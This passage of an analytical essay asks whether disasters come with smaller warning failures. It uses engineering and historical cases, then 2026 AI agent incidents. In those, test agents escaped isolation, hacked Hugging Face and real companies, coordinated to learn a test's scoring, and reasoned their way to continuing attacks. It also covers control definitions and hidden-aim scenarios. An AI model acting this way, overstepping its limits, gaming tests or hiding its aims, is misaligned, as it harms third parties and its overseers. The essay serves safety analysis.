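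*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, gives the best-known explanation of why the warnings had so little effect. Vaughan describes a "normalisation of deviance", in which people gradually come to accept what they once considered unsafe. After each damaged ring, engineers analysed the problem and judged the risk acceptable, and they started from that judgement the next time. By 1986 they expected some damage, so anyone who wanted to stop a launch had to show that this flight was different. Vaughan did not find that managers had knowingly broken NASA's rules to meet the schedule.

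### Columbia

NASA fixed the booster joint after *Challenger*, and O-rings did not destroy another shuttle. But it was already getting used to a different problem. The shuttle's design rules did not allow anything to fall from the external fuel tank and hit the orbiter, the part that carried the crew. Yet insulating foam came off on more than 80% of the 79 flights for which investigators later had usable images. Orbiters came back with an average of 143 dents in their heat-resistant tiles. Technicians repaired the dents, and NASA increasingly treated foam loss as a maintenance problem.

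Some of the largest pieces came from a foam ramp near the front of the tank. This ramp had lost foam on at least six flights before *Columbia*'s last flight. In October 2002 a piece hit one of *Atlantis*'s boosters without endangering the flight. NASA asked for a study of the cause but postponed the deadline until after *Columbia*'s mission.

On 16 January 2003, foam from the same ramp hit *Columbia*'s left wing 82 seconds after launch. Engineers wanted images of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them, partly because the managers believed foam could not do serious damage. On 1 February, hot gas entered through a hole in the wing, and the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven crew members.

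Six harmless losses of foam from the ramp were very little evidence that losing foam was safe. Even if each loss had a 39% chance of destroying the shuttle, there would have been a 5% chance that all six were harmless.

The O-ring data contained a pattern that analysts could have found before the Challenger accident. The foam record was less useful because it did not show what a large piece would do to the front edge of a wing. An experiment could have shown this. After the Columbia accident, investigators fired a piece of foam at a wing panel and made a hole about 40 centimetres wide.

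The loss of *Columbia* led to a major investigation and 29 recommendations, while the *Atlantis* strike led to very little. Desai says this is because NASA regarded the *Atlantis* flight as a success (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010). People in Dillon and Tinsley's experiment made the same mistake about the fictional spacecraft.

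Hindsight is a problem for Vaughan's theory too. If NASA had grounded the shuttle for every anomaly, the shuttle would hardly have flown, and nobody knows how many other problems NASA accepted that never caused an accident.

### What decides between learning and habituation?

The British sociologist Barry Turner described a similar process before either shuttle was lost. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he drew on 84 official reports on accidents in Britain to argue that a disaster usually has an incubation period. During this time, events build up that conflict with people's beliefs about danger, but nobody notices them or understands what they mean together.

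One of his main cases was Aberfan, a Welsh village where a heap of coal waste slid down a mountain in 1966 and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. Other heaps in the area had slid before, and local people had complained about the danger to the school. But the National Coal Board, which ran the mines, paid close attention to accidents underground and had no proper system for checking its waste heaps.

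Turner argued that people fail to learn when the warning signs fall outside what their organisation regards as a hazard, when the information is split among several people, or when officials dismiss complaints from outsiders. He thought it often takes a disaster to change an organisation's beliefs.

Researchers who study high-reliability organisations are more optimistic. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that do dangerous work with few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They and later researchers concluded that these organisations treat small errors as possible signs of a wider problem, reward people for reporting them, and let the person who knows most about a problem make the decision, whatever their rank. The organisations also spend heavily on training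 and backup equipment.

*Managing the Unexpected*, by Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, describes a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. His commanders sent airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and then publicly praised him. At NASA in 1986, by contrast, engineers who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe.

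The two accounts agree on much of what prevents learning, including poor communication and fear of blame, but disagree about how far an organisation can overcome these problems before it has a disaster. Perrow would add that in some systems overcoming them would not be enough to prevent one. Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, tries to reconcile the two accounts with a model in which an organisation improves by continually reporting incidents and correcting their causes. That seems a sensible middle position, but a model cannot show how many real organisations do this.

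The case studies also cannot show whether organisations generally learn from small failures or get used to them. Turner started from disasters, so he was bound to find organisations that had missed warnings, while the Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good safety records. Aircraft carriers may also be unusual, because they practise the same operations constantly and the navy can stop flying while a crew looks for a missing tool. To find out, researchers would have to follow organisations from a small failure onwards and record how each one responds.

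## When does a disaster come without smaller versions first?

An organisation can learn from small failures only if it has some. Under a heavy-tailed power law, a huge event can happen by chance before any medium-sized one, and dragon kings would make such jumps more common. Some disasters also come without smaller versions for reasons other than chance. The designers of a new technology may take too large a step, or millions of machines may share one fault. Harm may take decades to appear, an enemy may wait until it is ready, and people may suppress the small events.

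### A jump between trials

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected about 6 megatons, and Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, gives their predicted range as 4 to 8. The bomb yielded 15 megatons. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

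The bomb's designers had misjudged its fuel. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* explains that 40% of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6, which they knew would turn into tritium and feed the fusion reaction. They expected the rest, lithium-7, to contribute almost nothing, but the fast neutrons in the explosion split it too, producing more tritium.

Bravo was the first American test of a solid-fuel hydrogen bomb, and the designers built it at full scale without testing a smaller version first. It was less than one and a half times as powerful as an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1952, which yielded 10.4 megatons, but that test could not have revealed the mistake because the earlier bomb used liquid deuterium as fuel.

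The 1952 test was 46 times as powerful as the largest American explosion of the year before. Designers choose how large a test to attempt, so the sizes need not rise gradually, whereas random sizes might.

### One fault in many copies

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update to its software on Windows computers (*Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)*, CrowdStrike, 2024). Over 8.5 million machines crashed (*CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage*, Help Net Security). Television stations went off air and hospitals cancelled appointments (*CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*, The Independent). About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, according to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

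The fault dated from February, when CrowdStrike added a feature for detecting a new kind of attack. According to The Hacker News (2024), the main problem was that the feature's definition listed 21 inputs but the software supplied only 20. Converge Digest's *Crowdstrike posts Root Cause Analysis on July 19th Incident* (2024) records that the company released content for the feature in March and April. Those releases caused no trouble because they did not use the missing input. The July update did, so the software tried to read a value that was not there. Because the software runs in the core of the operating system, the whole computer crashed.

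Suppose a company has 1,000 computers, each with a 1% chance of crashing in a given year. If they crash independently, about ten will crash every year, and almost never fewer than three or more than twenty. If they crash only because of a shared fault that has a 1% chance of striking each year, the average is still ten a year, but a typical century has 99 years without a crash and one in which all 1,000 crash. The company should then expect a long record without crashes before the disaster.

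CrowdStrike could have caused a small failure first by sending the update to one machine in 1,000. About 8,500 would have crashed, and engineers could have stopped the release. Although this feature had no smaller version of the outage on record, the wider industry did. In April 2010 a faulty update from McAfee, another security company, disabled large numbers of Windows XP computers.

### Harm that appears late

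Manufacturers began selling chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 as a safe replacement for the poisonous or flammable gases in refrigerators. They were safe for the people who handled them, so decades of use produced no accidents that hinted at the danger to the ozone layer. Over several years, CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone.

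The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted in 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. By then CFCs were in refrigerators and air conditioners worldwide. Some of these gases last about a century in the atmosphere, so stopping production could not quickly undo the harm. Scientists expect Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level only in the 2060s.

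A delay between use and visible harm does the most damage when use is growing. If the use of a chemical doubles every five years and its harm takes twenty years to show, people will be using 16 times as much when they see the first harm as when they caused it. The early warning about CFCs came from laboratory chemistry, and counting small injuries would not have helped. The chemistry was convincing enough that the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing CFCs in 1978, seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole.

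### An opponent who waits

Attacks differ from accidents because enemies deliberately hide. An attacker who depends on surprise has good reason not to make a small attack first, because the defender would learn from it what the attacker can do and where.

Egypt and Israel agreed to a ceasefire along the Suez Canal in August 1970, and the front was mostly quiet for the next three years. Egypt held repeated exercises near the canal. In the spring of 1973, Israel thought some of these were preparations for war and called up reservists, but no attack came. On 6 October, Egypt attacked under cover of another exercise, while Syria attacked from the north. Israeli military intelligence had still rated war unlikely the day before. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

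Egypt's preparations left traces, and Egypt and Israel had fought a smaller war along the Suez Canal before the ceasefire. But the recent quiet was not good evidence of safety, and the false alarm in the spring made the real preparations easier to dismiss.

A calm border may be only weak evidence about whether an attack is coming. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a neighbour is planning a surprise attack this year. If it is, it keeps its soldiers under tight control, and the border has a 90% chance of staying quiet. If it isn't, occasional clashes break out, and the border has a 70% chance of staying quiet. By Bayes' rule, a quiet border then raises the chance that an attack is coming from 10% to 12.5%.

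### Putting out the small fires

In 1935 the US Forest Service adopted a policy of controlling every wildfire by 10 a.m. the day after it was reported. Many ecologists think this made later fires worse. In the dry pine forests of the American West, mild fires used to clear away dead needles and young trees every few years or decades. Where crews put those fires out, fuel built up, and the young trees grew tall enough to carry flames into the crowns of the old ones.

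In 1983 the geographer Richard Minnich compared the shrublands of southern California with similar land across the Mexican border, where people rarely fought fires. The Californian side had fewer but larger fires, which he attributed to firefighting. The ecologists Jon Keeley and C. J. Fotheringham disputed this explanation. They pointed out that enormous fires burned in southern California in the nineteenth century, long before effective firefighting, and argued that hot, dry autumn winds drive the largest fires through shrubs of almost any age.

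Both sides can be right, because the evidence that fire suppression enlarged later fires is strong for dry pine forests and weak for coastal shrubland. Climate also matters. John Abatzoglou and Park Williams estimated in 2016 that human-caused warming had roughly doubled the area of western American forest that burned between 1984 and 2015.

Fire suppression can distort the record even if fuel does not build up. Suppose 1,000 fires start, 950 in mild weather and 50 in extreme wind, and crews stop 99% of the mild ones and 60% of the windy ones. About ten mild fires and 20 windy ones escape, so extreme wind accounts for two thirds of the escaped fires despite being present at the start of only 5% of all fires. Mark Kreider and colleagues called this effect "suppression bias" in a 2024 simulation study and concluded that trying to put out every fire makes the remaining ones more severe on average.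 Crews in this example still prevent most large fires, but residents see few moderate fires before a severe one and may mistake the crews' success for low risk.

### When nobody is left to keep the record

We could never find evidence that a past event ended all life on Earth, because we would not be here to look, however often such events happen on planets like ours. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that this leads people to underestimate the risk. They call the part of possible history that we could not have lived to observe the "anthropic shadow".

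"Anthropic Shadow" gives the example of a volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a million years and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have no eruption and 500 would have one, with people surviving on 50 of those. Of the 550 planets that still had people, 50 would have an eruption in their past, or one in 11. The real chance was one in two, so an observer who relied on the historical frequency would underestimate the risk by a factor of 5.5. If the eruption were always fatal, no planet that still had people would have one in its past, however high the risk.

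The argument applies to asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and extreme solar flares, to the extent that scientists estimate their frequency from traces on Earth. Telescope surveys of asteroids reduce the bias because they don't depend on those traces. Ćirković and colleagues also rejected a well-known argument that particle colliders are safe because the Earth has survived 4.5 billion years of more energetic collisions from cosmic rays.

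*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) gives the most thorough reply. The calculation about the surviving planets is correct, but it leaves out the fact that a planet's survival is evidence that deadly eruptions are rare there, since a planet where they are common will probably not last long.

A longer record shows how the two effects combine. Suppose geologists find one eruption in a record covering 11 million years and want to know whether the chance of an eruption per million years is one in two or one in 11. As before, people survive an eruption 10% of the time. The calculation starts with a million planets for each of the two chances.

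| | Chance of one in two | Chance of one in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Planets at the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Planets with people after 11 million years | 1,393 | 391,000 |
| Of these, planets with exactly one past eruption | 537 | 38,600 |

Survival alone favours the lower risk by about 281 to 1. Among the surviving planets, 39% of the dangerous ones have a single past eruption, against 10% of the safer ones, so a single eruption favours the higher risk by about 4 to 1. The shadow argument uses only this second comparison. Together, the two comparisons favour the lower risk by 72 to 1, exactly as if the geologists had tossed a coin 11 times and seen one head. The observed frequency of one in 11 is therefore still a sensible estimate.

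Thomas adds that a Martian who watched the Earth from safety would reach the same answer from the same facts. Unlike us, the Martian could have seen the Earth destroyed, but the answer depends on the evidence each observer actually has.

Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022) makes a similar case with Russian roulette. A player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player who survives the first round can keep the same gun or switch for the second. Someone who plans to keep the gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while someone who plans to switch has about a one in 1,000 chance, because they will have to face the dangerous gun in one of the rounds. The view that survivors learn nothing from surviving implies, wrongly, that the choice makes no difference.

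Crisford could make the shadow argument work only by assuming that many planets have life and that we should reason as if we were picked at random from the observers at the same point in their planet's history. That choice of comparison group looks arbitrary, and a wider group removes the effect or turns it into a different argument. Taylor's *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* (2023) applies the two leading theories of how people should reason about their own existence to a Cold War that had either a 99% or a 10% chance of causing extinction. Under both theories, our survival favours the lower risk by 90 to 1.

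Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, tried to avoid the bias instead. If events that destroy whole regions of space were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before one struck. The Earth formed fairly late, so such events must be rare. Tegmark and Bostrom estimate with 95% confidence that they are at least 2.5 billion years apart on average. Thomas calculates that simply counting the 13.7 billion years without one gives a minimum of 4.5 billion, so the correction discards useful evidence.

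The critics have the better argument, but a clean record can still be weak evidence simply because it is short. *Datasets that change the odds you exist* (Dynomight, 2024) gives an example in which even a 1% risk of nuclear war each year would leave a 54% chance of 62 years without one.

Survivorship bias also occurs when someone picks a sample because its members survived. In an example from Thomas, a researcher finds ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is almost no evidence about the diet, since anyone who had died of a heart attack could not be in the group. It would be good evidence if the researcher had chosen the ten when they were young. A safety record that covers only the companies still in business has the same flaw.

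### Conditions that favour or defeat warning

| | Small events are likely to give warning if | Disaster may come without them if |
|---|---|---|
| Steps between trials | Each trial is slightly larger than the last and uses the same design | Designers make a large jump or change how the system works |
| Copies | Copies fail independently, or changes reach a few of them first | One fault reaches every copy at once |
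| Delay | Harm appears soon after exposure | Use grows for years before harm appears |
| Opponents | Nobody gains by hiding the danger | An opponent gains from surprise |
| Suppression | People record the small events they stop | People stop small events and count only those that escape |
| Survivors | The record includes systems that failed | The record includes only systems that survived |

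## What does the record of AI failures show so far?

Self-driving cars meet several of the conditions under which small failures are likely to give warning. A crash does its harm at once, nobody gains by hiding the danger until later, and American regulators require companies to report even minor crashes. Companies also record how far each car drives, which is a good measure of exposure. The record is much harder to interpret for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for example by running programs or using websites.

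### Self-driving cars

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes its crash rates and compares them with those of human drivers in the areas where it operates. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
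|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The comparison requires some adjustments. For example, Waymo raises the human injury rate because about a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police. An independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, gives a similar result over a shorter distance. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles and reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile.

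We can't yet learn much about deaths from these figures. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would average 2.7 fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven, with about a 25% chance of one or none. A fleet no safer than human drivers could easily look much safer. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that Waymo's rate was below the human one. Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to judge, and doesn't report deaths separately.

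Waymo's ratio of serious to minor crashes is lower than that of human drivers, which makes it harder to estimate deaths from lesser crashes, as Heinrich's followers did in factories. Waymo's percentages imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death out of 183 with any injury, or one in 61. For human drivers, the ratio is about one in 18. At the human ratio, we would expect about ten serious crashes for Waymo, and the chance of three or fewer would be only about 1%.

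The ratio probably differs because Waymo's cars have a different mix of crashes. They have 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes, which are often mild, make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. A forecaster who used the human ratio would have expected too many serious crashes from Waymo, but could expect too few serious failures from another kind of AI system.

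The rates also apply only to the conditions in which the cars drove. Quartz (2026) points out that Waymo's cars use only urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo also leaves freeways out of the comparison and combines crashes from many versions of its software. Because the cars share software, a faulty update could affect many of them at once, as CrowdStrike's update did with computers, even if past versions had a good average record.

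### Counting incidents from the news

The best-known lists of AI failures do not measure exposure. The AI Incident Database, a public archive that opened in 2020, collects reports of harm or near harm involving AI, mostly from the news. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to find such events in news articles for its own monitor.

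The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm to people's health, rights or property, to critical infrastructure, or to communities or the environment (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*). It defines an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. A chatbot's recommendation of a dangerous drug dose would be an incident if a patient took the dose and became ill, and a hazard if a nurse noticed the mistake in time.

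Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, up 56% from 149 in 2023. The use of AI grew too. By OpenAI's figures, ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 300 million in December 2024. The number of incidents per weekly ChatGPT user fell by about half, but this is probably the wrong measure because many incidents involve other systems, such as those that make fake videos. The count also depends on which failures interest journalists, so it cannot show whether AI is becoming safer or more dangerous.

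The databases are also a poor guide to causes. They rely on voluntary and mostly public information, as Ezell and colleagues point out, so they usually lack an agent's activity logs and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Without these, an investigator often can't tell whether two similar incidents had the same cause.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one. They were taking a test of hacking ability in an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet, and they got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Fortune (2026) reports that they took tens of thousands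 of automated actions to steal the answers to the test.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and gave a somewhat different account in August. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly meant to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

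An OpenAI spokesperson called the July incident "unprecedented", according to Fortune (2026). Its scale may have been, but there may have been earlier signs. OODA Loop's *What Happened* claims that OpenAI's models had already set up a message board during training and used it to share ways to hack and cheat. If so, the board was a clear precursor. However, this account is a critic's reconstruction, and the relevant signs are easy to pick out in hindsight.

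The attack led another AI company, Anthropic, to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. In each case, a model had to find a piece of secret information stored on a fictional target. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a mistake in the test's setup gave it access.

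In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It did this in four runs and reached a database of several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers, and used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's systems. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

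Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems in January. The same outside company built the tests in all four cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* links that company to breaches at three laboratories. Because these breaches are connected, like the three core melts that a single tsunami caused at Fukushima, they are weaker evidence of how often AI agents escape than the same number from unrelated tests would be.

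### Months before anyone knew

| Incident | When it happened | When the laboratory found it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's first three | April at the earliest | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | August | September |

Anthropic's models broke into real systems in January and April, before the Hugging Face attack that Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* described as the first publicly known case of its kind. These smaller incidents couldn't serve as a warning because nobody had noticed them. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July report had not detected the break-ins, and Anthropic had not yet been able to reach the third.

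The first disclosure in July led Anthropic to look for other incidents, so the cluster of disclosures that month does not show that incidents suddenly became more common. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish a pattern across the industry. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus nevertheless expects more such incidents because companies deal with problems only after they appear.

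### Two rates that can't be compared

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. Anthropic's July review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or one in 23,500. The first rate is about 1,900 times as high as the second, but differences in the tests and in what each organisation counted could explain most of the gap.

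The largest difference is probably internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the internet in the test that led to its report. Anthropic's 141,006 runs are all those in which it thought a model could have obtained access, and many of the models may never have had an open connection. The rate would be 0.6% if only 1,000 runs had one, and 6% if only 100 did, which is close to the institute's figure.

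The numerators also differ, because Anthropic counted only unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, while an unsanctioned action need not involve breaking into anything. Four of Anthropic's six runs were of the same test with the same target, so the six runs are closer to three independent events.

Anthropic's later search shows how much the incident rate depends on which transcripts are counted. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from tasks unrelated to hacking. It found no further incidents as serious as those four, which involved seven runs in all. Seven in 481 million is one in 69 million, about 3,000 times lower than the July figure, even though the models were no safer.

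Anthropic also built a simulation of the situation that Mythos 5 had faced. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in it about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These figures may not carry over to real systems, because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

A rate of 80% in one situation is compatible with a rate of one in millions across all uses. To predict the number of future incidents, a forecaster would need to know how often such situations arise and how often a model does harm in them. The simulation gives a rough idea of how often a model does harm, but the situations could quickly become more or less common as companies give agents longer tasks and more access to the internet.

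The number of known incidents is also only a minimum. Anthropic's first search missed the transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic later tested software that looks for dangerous behaviour in a model's chain of thought. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated as accurate the model's written claim that its environment was simulated.

### Were the tests at fault, or the models?

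A sceptic can reasonably argue that these agents were tools pursuing the tasks people had given them, in tests that people had failed to isolate. Anthropic took a similar view of its own incidents in July. It had told its models to break into a target, wrongly told them they had no internet access, and not told them which systems were off limits. It therefore considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure to align the models, that is, to make them behave as their developers intend. The Next Web also blames the way laboratories buy tests from outside suppliers, rather than four independent failures by models.

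Anthropic revised its view after a longer investigation. Researchers restarted the models from various points in the original runs and changed the evidence they were given. When the researchers made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the responses that its actions had produced, without the rest of the run, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

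Anthropic now thinks its models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and that they were reckless in pursuing their tasks. It had already reported milder examples of both behaviours, but its pre-release tests had not shown how severe the problem was. It also regrets using what the models wrote to make strong claims about what they believed.

The results for the other two models were mixed. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. The research model had stopped by itself, which Anthropic found encouraging in July. But when researchers restarted that model, it usually continued the attack, so the earlier stop may have been luck.

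The Hugging Face attack is harder to blame on poor isolation alone than Anthropic's incidents are, because OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, while Anthropic's used a connection that someone had left open. But the sceptics are right that isolation matters. Anthropic says none of its incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. It also found no sign that its models had goals beyond their tasks, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done.

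The sceptical reading is therefore a good reason not to treat these incidents as evidence that AI systems have plans of their own. It is less reassuring about harm, because an agent that damages a stranger's systems while trying to finish an exercise does as much damage as one with a hidden aim.

### What counts as a control incident?

In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published definitions that could make future counts more consistent. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test "super intelligence" agents, its term for highly capable AI agents.

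A control incident occurs when one or more agents, without direction from their operator or an attacker, take significant actions that compromise limits set by the operator. These limits may be explicit or implicit, and may define the task or protect human oversight. A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of becoming one.

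Unlike the OECD's definition of an incident, the US agencies' definition of a control incident does not require harm. If an agent got out of its test environment, looked at a public website and did nothing else, the OECD would count this as a hazard at most, but the US agencies could count it as a control incident. If a monitor had stopped the agent just before it got out, that would be a control near-miss. A control near-miss can therefore be two steps away from harm, while a near miss in aviation is usually one step away.

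The US definition also leaves out some harmful events. If an AI agent follows instructions that a criminal hid in an email and leaks a customer's bank details, the OECD would count the leak as an incident. The US agencies wouldn't treat it as primarily a control incident, because an attacker directed it.

The definitions suit forecasters looking for precursors, since they cover escapes that happened to do no damage. But organisations will have to decide which actions are "significant" and how to score their severity, and the agencies list severity scores as an area for future work. Two laboratories could therefore report different numbers of incidents for the same behaviour. Because reporting is voluntary, the most careful laboratory may report the most incidents and so appear the most dangerous. To compare laboratories, researchers would also need to know how many runs each had done and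 how much access the agents had.

### A heavy-tailed model without data

Theory might fill some of the gap left by the lack of data. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, argues that losses from AI could have a heavy tail if systems jump suddenly from a safe state to a dangerous one. In this model, a quantity α varies at random. It might represent computing power, for example, or the strength of an attack on the system. The loss Y is zero while α is below a critical value α_c. In one version of the model, the loss above that value grows with the size of the overshoot:

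Y = C(α − α_c)^k

where C and k are positive constants. The chance of a very large loss therefore depends on how likely α is to go far beyond the threshold.

In Perrier's main example, if the loss is the square of the system's distance from its safe state, k equals 1 and the loss is proportional to the overshoot. The loss and the overshoot then have the same kind of distribution, so the model has a power-law tail in this example only if the modeller assumes one for α.

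In another version, the loss becomes infinite as α approaches the threshold from above. This can produce a power law even if α has no heavy tail. But it implies that a system barely past the threshold does more damage than one far past it, which is hard to believe. Perrier's main theorem also combines the two versions, although they conflict. The theorem assumes that the overshoot needed to cause a given loss shrinks towards zero as the loss gets larger, whereas in the main example it grows.

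The model also assumes that a system does little or no harm before it reaches the threshold. If that were true, harmful incidents would give no warning that a system was getting close. But the model can't be evidence for this assumption.

Perrier acknowledges that data on AI risk are scarce, and does not fit the model to any data. To test it, researchers would have to identify α in a real system, measure how it varies, and record the losses on both sides of the threshold. The 2026 incidents cannot replace those measurements. Even if Anthropic's four incidents were independent and followed a power law, the standard error of the tail exponent would be about half the estimate. There is also no obvious unit for comparing several hundred rows of a company's data with 15 computers that ran a malicious package.

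## Would a catastrophic AI failure be preceded by smaller ones?

The AI incidents of 2026 are too few and too varied to extrapolate from, so people have to judge whether an AI catastrophe would come with warning by reasoning from how companies build AI systems and how a dangerous one would behave. In this debate, "catastrophe" usually means that AI systems kill or permanently disempower nearly everyone.

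Much of the argument goes back to a question on a forum for AI safety researchers, *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* (Kokotajlo, 2020). Kokotajlo defined a warning shot as an event that would change the minds of more than half of the people who then dismissed the risk. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, replied that this was a high bar, and that COVID-19 would probably not meet it for pandemics. He expected plenty of warnings that would meet a lower bar. Kokotajlo agreed that much of their disagreement came from the definition, and that a series of small events could persuade people as well as one large one.

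These definitions depend on how people react, as does the one in *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), which counts a warning shot as successful only if it leads to effective action. *Preparing for a warning shot* (2026) defines a warning shot as "a non-existential public display of misalignment". This definition is better for asking whether small failures would come first, because it doesn't depend on reactions.

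### Weaker systems come first

Companies build weaker AI systems before stronger ones, and many people use each generation before the next arrives. In a comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), a response to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, one alignment researcher argued that this progression would give warning. Today's systems do short coding tasks. Later ones would do an intern's work, then a senior employee's, and then manage teams of other systems. The researcher argued that if these systems had dangerous aims, they could avoid giving warning only by hiding those aims perfectly at every stage, while still making mistakes at everything else.

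How reassuring this is depends on how closely people are watching. Suppose a system with a hidden aim reveals it once in 100,000 tasks. Over ten million tasks, it will slip about 100 times. People are almost certain to catch it if they notice and understand one slip in 20, but have only about a 10% chance if they notice and understand one in 1,000. Most of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into in 2026 had not noticed, so we can't rule out a rate as low as one in 1,000.

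A large jump in ability between generations would also make warning less likely, as it did with the Castle Bravo bomb. The same researcher doubted that a method of aligning models would work one day and fail completely after a single 16-hour training run. Another commenter replied that models often look well behaved under light training but learn to exploit flaws in the scoring when developers train them harder.

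In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the harm an AI does need not grow in proportion to its ability. They say an AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. That may well be true, but to give warning, a weaker system only has to do enough harm for people to notice, which is much less than destroying a tenth of the planet.

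### Are the systems different enough to fail separately?

Suppose 200 AI systems reach a stage at which each has a 1% chance of trying something drastic and failing. If they act independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one tries and fails. If they are copies that always act alike, the chance is 1%, and all 200 would then act together, which makes failure less likely.

Hubinger, in *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020), expected something close to the second case. He thought developers would copy whatever had worked before, so advanced systems would be very similar and either all aligned or all misaligned. If the first system deceived its developers without being caught, the others could wait with it and then turn on people together.

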